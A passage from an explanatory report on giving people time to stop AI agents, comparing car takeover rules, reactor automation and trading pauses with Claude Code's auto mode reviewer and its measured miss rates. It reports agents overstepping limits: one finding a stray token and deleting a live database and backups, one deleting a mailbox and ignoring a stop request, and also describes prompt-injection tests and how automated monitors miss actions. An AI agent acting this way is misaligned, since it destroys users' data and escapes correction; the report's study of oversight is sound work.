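3. start to stop by itself if the driver still hasn't responded, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began
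4. turn on its hazard lights and slow to a halt, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car whose driver never responds would travel this far after the request:

distance = 36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 524 metres

That takes about 19 seconds. If the car knows in advance where its automation must end, such as at a motorway exit, it has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point. If the problem is unexpected, such as a load that has just fallen off a truck, the car must ask as soon as it detects it, and the driver may have less than ten seconds. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

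Ten seconds is a reasonable choice given the takeover experiments. It is more than three times the average takeover time and longer than the roughly seven seconds distracted drivers need to regain situation awareness. A few drivers will still respond too late or not at all, so the car also has to be able to stop.

The regulation deals with attention as well as time. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, from the previous 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Anything playing on the car's screens stops when the request begins.

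Carmakers pay for the sensors and backup systems, and other road users bear some of the risk. A car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, and the hazard in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes was a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane. Approval involves tests on a track and on public roads, so there is good evidence that carmakers can build a car that waits for its driver. There is much less evidence that giving drivers ten seconds to take over prevents crashes, because carmakers have sold few cars with these systems.

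The rule also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Walter Huang's Tesla was following lines into a wedge of road as if the wedge were a lane, so nothing triggered a ten-second countdown.

The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States. It also lists several sets of amendments since the 2023 text, the latest from January 2026. Its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists these rules as Regulation 185 and notes late changes to the fallback requirements. A UN official says in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that he expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

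### Thirty minutes in a reactor

Operators cannot pause a nuclear reactor while they decide what to do. Even after the chain reaction stops, the fuel initially gives off heat at about 6% of the full-power rate, and that heat has to be removed. Designers therefore give operators time by making the plant's first protective actions automatic.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the principle in *Early initiation of safety systems* that safety systems should start automatically and need no human help when faults develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Operators can spend that half hour reading instruments, finding the right procedure and consulting each other.

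*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 version of a US standard for the same decision. The standard sets timing criteria for whether a designer may rely on an operator to start a safety system or has to automate it. The criteria include safety margins, so an operator who could only just finish the task in time isn't fast enough. Designers of AI agents could apply the same test before relying on a user to stop anything.

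Plant owners pay for the extra pumps, sensors and control circuits, and they lose output when a false alarm shuts the reactor down.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is evidence of both the value and the limits of automatic protection. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes in, but a few minutes later the operators cut the flow because a misleading reading suggested that the system held too much water. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on. The automation had given them time, but they misread the situation and made it worse by overriding the pumps. The user of an AI agent could make a similar mistake by releasing a payment that the software had correctly held.

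### Five seconds in a market

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed within minutes, along with a heavily traded contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The two US market regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers came forward.

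Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting new orders arrive. This is also a single case, and the price might have recovered without the pause. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept trading at absurd prices, some at one cent. The exchanges had to cancel more than 20,000 trades afterwards.

Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The pause applies on every exchange, so traders can't avoid it by going to another one. The pauses stop people from trading when they want to, and they can cause other problems. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold a basket of shares, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. China dropped a market-wide pause in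 January 2016 after four days of trading. It had closed the market early twice, and many people blamed the closures on traders who rushed to sell before the pause took effect.

The brokerage Knight Capital had no automatic stop when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders without keeping track of how many it had filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million unintended trades and lost more than $460 million on them.

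Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers misbehave too. They had missed a better opportunity in the hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

An SEC rule already required brokers to check orders against preset financial limits before sending them to an exchange. Knight had such limits, but hadn't connected them to the account where the unwanted trades piled up. At the average rate of loss, an automatic stop after one minute would have saved about $450 million. These checks cost brokers money and delay each order by far less than a second. The Knight case is strong evidence of what can happen without them, but not of how often they work.

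### Where to hold an agent

A language model produces text, and other software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into an action. The harness is a natural place to put a delay. For example, if the model outputs a request to send an email, the harness can save the email in a drafts folder instead.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) build such stops into the design of a whole application. At each checkpoint, the work pauses until a person gives permission or supplies missing information. Software outside the agents enforces the limits, so the application doesn't rely on agents to restrain themselves. Their prototype shows that the idea is feasible, but not how many mistakes people would catch at the checkpoints.

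Different actions call for different kinds of delay:

| Measure | What it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan before work starts | Long tasks where the approach matters, such as moving a database | The agent changes its plan after an error |
| Drafts in place of sent messages | Emails, invoices and public posts | Nobody opens the drafts, or thousands pile up |
| Isolated test environment | Code and scripts | The agent can reach the live system, or the copy differs from it |
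| Delayed deletion | Emails, files and databases | The agent can also empty the trash, or nobody notices in time |
| Spending limit | Purchases, refunds and rented computers | A wrong payment is below the limit |
| Gradual release | Software with many users | The fault is rare, or the first users are untypical |
| Backup that the agent can't reach | Deleted or overwritten data | The backup is old, or the harm is a leak |

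A test environment protects the live system only if the agent cannot get from one to the other. PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy, but a stray access token let it reach the live database.

Spending limits need to cover totals as well as single payments. Knight needed a limit of this sort. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, and a fault makes it issue a $100 refund every minute, it would give away $6,000 in an hour without breaking the rule. A daily cap of $1,000 would stop it after ten refunds.

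With gradual release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and waits before giving it to the rest. In the earlier billing example, a faulty program sent 35 wrong invoices before anyone reviewed it. If only 10% of invoices had gone through the new version, three or four clients would have received a wrong bill. But gradual release reveals a fault only if the first users use the broken part. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, and this gave no warning because the fault appeared only when the new kind of trading began.

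Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last one. PocketOS's most recent independent copy was three months old. With hourly copies, it would have lost at most an hour of bookings. Backups also need to be stored where the agent has no access, because a single command could otherwise delete both the data and its backups, as happened at PocketOS.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 contributors, surveys such methods. One proposal, from Google Cloud, is to bundle an agent's actions into groups that a person can reverse as a unit. If an agent has edited 200 files, for example, undoing only some of the edits could leave the program worse than before. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the system it runs in, which could be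 the company using the agent or the platform hosting it. That seems right, since only Railway could recover PocketOS's database.

They also describe a "watch mode" in OpenAI's browsing agent, which requires the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email. This resembles the driver monitoring in the UN regulation and has the same weakness, which is that software can detect whether a user is present more easily than whether they understand what they are looking at.

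### A mailbox emptied overnight

Suppose a user asks an agent at 5 pm on Tuesday to delete old newsletters, then goes home. The agent misreads the request and deletes all 12,000 emails in the mailbox, at a steady pace over three minutes. The user finds out at 9 am on Wednesday, 16 hours later.

If deletion is immediate and permanent, the emails are gone, and staying to watch would have saved only some of them. If the mail service keeps deleted emails for 24 hours, the user still has eight hours to restore everything.

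| When the user responds | Emails kept without a recovery period | Emails kept with 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute, while watching | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| After 16 hours, the next morning | 0 | 12,000 |
| After 64 hours, on Monday morning | 0 | 0 |

The first row applies only if the agent stops when the user tells it to, which Summer Yue's did not. The last row applies if the agent deletes the emails on a Friday. A user who checks email only on weekday mornings could recover emails deleted on four out of five weekday evenings. A 72-hour recovery period would also cover an ordinary weekend, but the deleted emails would have to be stored for two more days.

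A user would easily notice an empty mailbox, but if the agent had deleted only 40 emails from one client, the user might not find out until the client called a month later, long after even a 72-hour recovery period had ended. A notice from the mail service at 5:03 pm, giving the number of emails deleted and the deadline for restoring them, would probably help more than a longer recovery period. The notice should come from the mail service because an agent that has misread its instructions may mistakenly report that it deleted some newsletters.

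The agent must also be unable to shorten the period. If it can empty the trash, the user may have no time. Railway had a similar gap until it extended the 48-hour period for deletions on its website to deletions by other software.

Restoring the emails doesn't undo everything. If one of them moved a Wednesday meeting to 8 am, the user has already missed it.

### A legal duty to allow a stop

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to have a way for people to stop them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate:

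- monitor the system and understand its limits
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and safety functions in products such as medical devices. The duty usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding or email agent, so it wouldn't have covered PocketOS's agent.

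The UN regulation for cars sets a minimum time for people to respond, but Article 14 doesn't. The closest it comes is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, so any action has to wait for those checks. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

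The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will oversee compliance. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover

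Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The phrase "safe state" may be the most demanding part of Article 14. A car at 130 km/h needs several seconds and a clear stretch of road to reach one, while an agent writing a report can stop safely at almost any moment. Some office tasks are harder to interrupt. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Builders can avoid this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent shutting an intruder out of a company's network also can't safely wait until staff return on Monday.

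### What waiting costs

Companies buy agents partly for their speed, and making agents wait for people loses some of it. An agent that takes two seconds per action would finish a task of 1,000 actions in about 33 minutes, but a person who spent a minute checking each action would need almost 17 hours. Few companies would pay for an agent that had to wait for all those checks.

The usual reply is that only a few actions need to wait for approval. If 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the person has eight to approve, which adds eight minutes. The agent can often do other work in the meantime, and agents at Anthropic already spend most of their time waiting for people. Singapore's guidance, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, similarly calls for approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user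 has set.

The reply is persuasive for programming, where most actions are edits that someone can discard. It is weaker for an agent that answers customers, because all the agent does is send messages that can't be undone. A company that sends 1,000 messages a day would again need 17 hours of approvals a day. It could hold for approval only the messages that promise money or close an account, but then it would have to accept some mistakes in the rest.

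Someone also has to know which actions are irreversible. PocketOS's founder didn't know that his token could delete a database. A cautious builder would hold every action not known to be reversible for human approval, then shorten the list with experience. The agent would therefore be slowest when it is new, while buyers are still deciding whether it is worth having.

The objection applies much less to measures that let people undo an action. Delayed deletion and separate backups don't slow the agent, and the company pays mainly for storage. Railway could extend its recovery period without making agents wait, because a script can treat the data as deleted while Railway keeps a copy. However, prompt deletion is sometimes the goal, as when a customer asks a company to erase their personal data.

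Companies under commercial pressure are therefore more likely to cut back approvals than recovery periods. This already seems to be happening. Anthropic has made automated approval the default in Claude Code, and users can let Claude send Gmail messages without asking. In driving, nuclear power and share trading, regulators imposed the delay on every competitor, so no firm could gain by dropping it. Most agents face no such rule, and a company that holds its agents' emails for an hour has to compete with companies that don't.

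## Whether automated reviewers can cover the short windows

Automated reviewers stop many harmful actions that people would approve, and they don't tire. They do much worse when the harm isn't apparent from the command itself, or when it is unclear what the user has allowed. The same idea has a longer record in cars, many of which can brake by themselves when the driver reacts too late.

### Brakes that act when the driver is late

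Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision and warns the driver. The car brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond, and brakes harder if the driver brakes too weakly.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates how many crashes this prevents. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road safety agency, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

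| Type of crash | Fewer crashes in cars with automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injuries | 41.8% |
| Hitting and injuring a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% |

To allow for some cars being on the road more than others, the researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind, which their own brakes shouldn't affect. The counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) give:

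with automatic braking: 115,248 ÷ 364,432 ≈ 0.32

without it: 467,649 ÷ 618,350 ≈ 0.76

reduction = 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 58%

The researchers estimated the reduction at 49% after adjusting for differences between drivers, roads and vehicles. A separate analysis based on mileage found a 50% reduction, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

The records show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so part of the benefit may come from drivers who heard the warning and braked. The system worked less well in the dark, in wet weather, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a large truck. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which carmakers don't design these systems to handle.

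Automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes it is best suited to, and far fewer of those involving pedestrians. An automated reviewer of an AI agent's actions has a harder judgement to make, because deleting a folder may be what the user asked for or a disastrous mistake, whereas no driver wants to hit the car in front. The reviewer does have the advantage that the agent waits for its decision, so it has no deadline to meet. Its speed mainly makes it practical to check thousands of actions.

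### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps by which auto mode decides whether an action may run:

1. Fixed rules let routine actions through, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, where users can normally review the changes later.
2. A model makes a quick yes-or-no check of everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It leans towards blocking.
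3. If the quick check flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the decision returns to the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the session.

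The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", it should stop the agent from deleting branches (separate lines of work) on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

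Anthropic's list also includes an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials. PocketOS's agent found its access token this way, so a reviewer of this kind might have stopped the agent before it sent the request that deleted the database.

The fifth step resembles the takeover request in a car with conditional automation, including the automatic stop if nobody responds. But a user who comes back after an hour finds the agent where it stopped, so the user doesn't have to take over within a few seconds.

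### Wrong blocks and missed actions

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

With both checks, auto mode wrongly blocked 40 of the 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 overreaching ones. The second check removed about 810 false alarms, but it also let through about five overreaching actions that the quick check had caught. Without the second check, the reviewer would have blocked about one in 12 ordinary actions, and users might soon have switched it off.

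With a sample of only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the sample were random. It isn't random, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. That leaves out overreach nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Employees had by definition caught all the actions they refused, so a reviewer that missed any of those did worse than the employees.

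In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. The company tried changing the model's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every prompt, but arguably worse for people who check each action carefully.

A 17% miss rate also adds up. If an agent attempts ten overreaching actions over several months, and the reviewer misses each with the same independent probability, the chance that at least one gets through is:

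1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 0.84

### Flagged sessions under each system

Anthropic reports that in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it.

Users had chosen auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Anthropic had told users that auto mode didn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, they kept their riskiest work under manual approval, and manual sessions would have contained more serious harm even if auto mode did nothing to prevent it.

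The comparison also depends on how often Anthropic's safety systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because the latter ran longer. The shares of all sessions with serious harm would be:

manual approval: 1% × 6.3% = 0.063%

auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072%

Auto mode would then look slightly worse. The flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones or the number of sessions in each group. Session length could also bias the comparison the other way, since an agent has more chances to do harm in a longer session.

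If the model grading the actions overlooks the same kinds of harm as auto mode's reviewer, it will fail to count the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed. Having people grade a sample from both groups would show how much this matters.

Anthropic wants customers to leave its agents running for hours, so it gains from a favourable result, but it also published the unflattering 17% miss rate. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode does better than typical manual approval, but the size of the difference could easily be wrong.

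### What outside tests found

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It had arranged two outside tests before the August switch.

Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so learning the first set doesn't fully explain the improvement.

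Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode itself helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous requests of the kind that people who run software systems make, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the request permitted. This was partly because auto mode allows edits to project files without a check, and those edits were 36.8% of all the actions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out that the requests deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, so the right decision was sometimes open to dispute.

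| What auto mode had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|
| Generated attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Overstepping after ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so small differences between their results mean little. In general, auto mode does well when an action is plainly dangerous and badly when the hard part is working out what the user meant.

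*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a task ended in harm. On 682 programming tasks that contained a hazard, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. On another 102 tasks, where the harm lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, and most of the software around the agent also differed in the runs without approval. These results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well Anthropic's own version works.

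The design's weakness is that the text of a command may not show what the command will do. An instruction to clear out temporary files might delete only those files in one project and the source code in another. A stricter reviewer doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues tried one that judged from text alone, it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment with no network connection. A model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code, the share of tasks with the harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, slightly longer than the average driver's takeover.

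The researchers designed Caper and built the second set of tasks, so another group should repeat the comparison. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a real email. But it keeps an action reversible for just long enough to examine it, so many commands no longer have to be reviewed in a short window.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation and prefers to limit what agents can reach. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher found a working attack that auto mode didn't stop. Anthropic responded that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort check, not a security guarantee.

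### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistake

In auto mode, one Claude model reviews the work of another. If both tend to mistake a live database for a test copy, the reviewer may approve deleting it for the same reason the agent proposed to. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents them from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't remove any errors both models tend to make.

Nobody has measured how often this happens in auto mode. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews by other Claude models, acknowledges that such graders can favour work like their own. Anthropic's 52 examples of overreaching actions are few but useful here because people noticed at least some of them, whereas a test set that a model generates or grades may leave out the mistakes that models overlook.

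A reviewer from a different company than the agent might help, but when Wu and colleagues tried this pairing, most of the tasks with harm hidden in a tool still ended badly. The reviewer lacked the information it needed, and a different model would have lacked it too. People don't necessarily provide an independent view either. In the tester experiment, they caught hardly any of the commands that auto mode missed.

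### What remains for people

Someone still has to decide what an agent may do, but they can decide before the work starts, without time pressure. In auto mode, users can list the servers they trust and the actions they want to forbid. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of harmless tasks in which removing an explicit statement of what was allowed raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Stating a job's limits in a sentence or two may therefore prevent more harm than watching the agent work.

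People also have to judge plans, because a reviewer that checks one action at a time could approve every step of a project that was a bad idea from the start. Users already question plans far more often than single commands.

Users also handle the decisions that the automated reviewer sends back. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions at random, a session would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 wrong blocks, and three in a row would be extremely rare. Real errors probably come in clusters, because an agent may retry nearly the same action. Even so, a decision sent back to the user should usually mean that something needs attention, unlike a typical permission prompt. The user may then need several minutes to find out what the agent was trying to do.

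Auditing is harder, because a reviewer's misses look just like its correct approvals. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching and the reviewer misses 17% of those, about one action in 5,900 is a miss, and a random sample of 100 actions has less than a 2% chance of containing any. Auditors would do better to concentrate on deletions, payments and messages, or to plant harmful actions in a test system and count how many the reviewer catches.

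After weeks without trouble, users may see little reason to check what the automated reviewer allowed, and they may come to expect more of it than it can do, as some drivers did of Autopilot. Relying on auto mode removes a real check for users who used to read each command, but not for those who had already switched off every prompt.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Automated review of routine commands could make that advice easier to follow, because a programmer with only one deletion to judge can spend ten minutes finding out what it will affect. But the programmer has to know beforehand that the work is high-stakes, and PocketOS's agent was working on a login problem in a test copy, which may not have seemed so.
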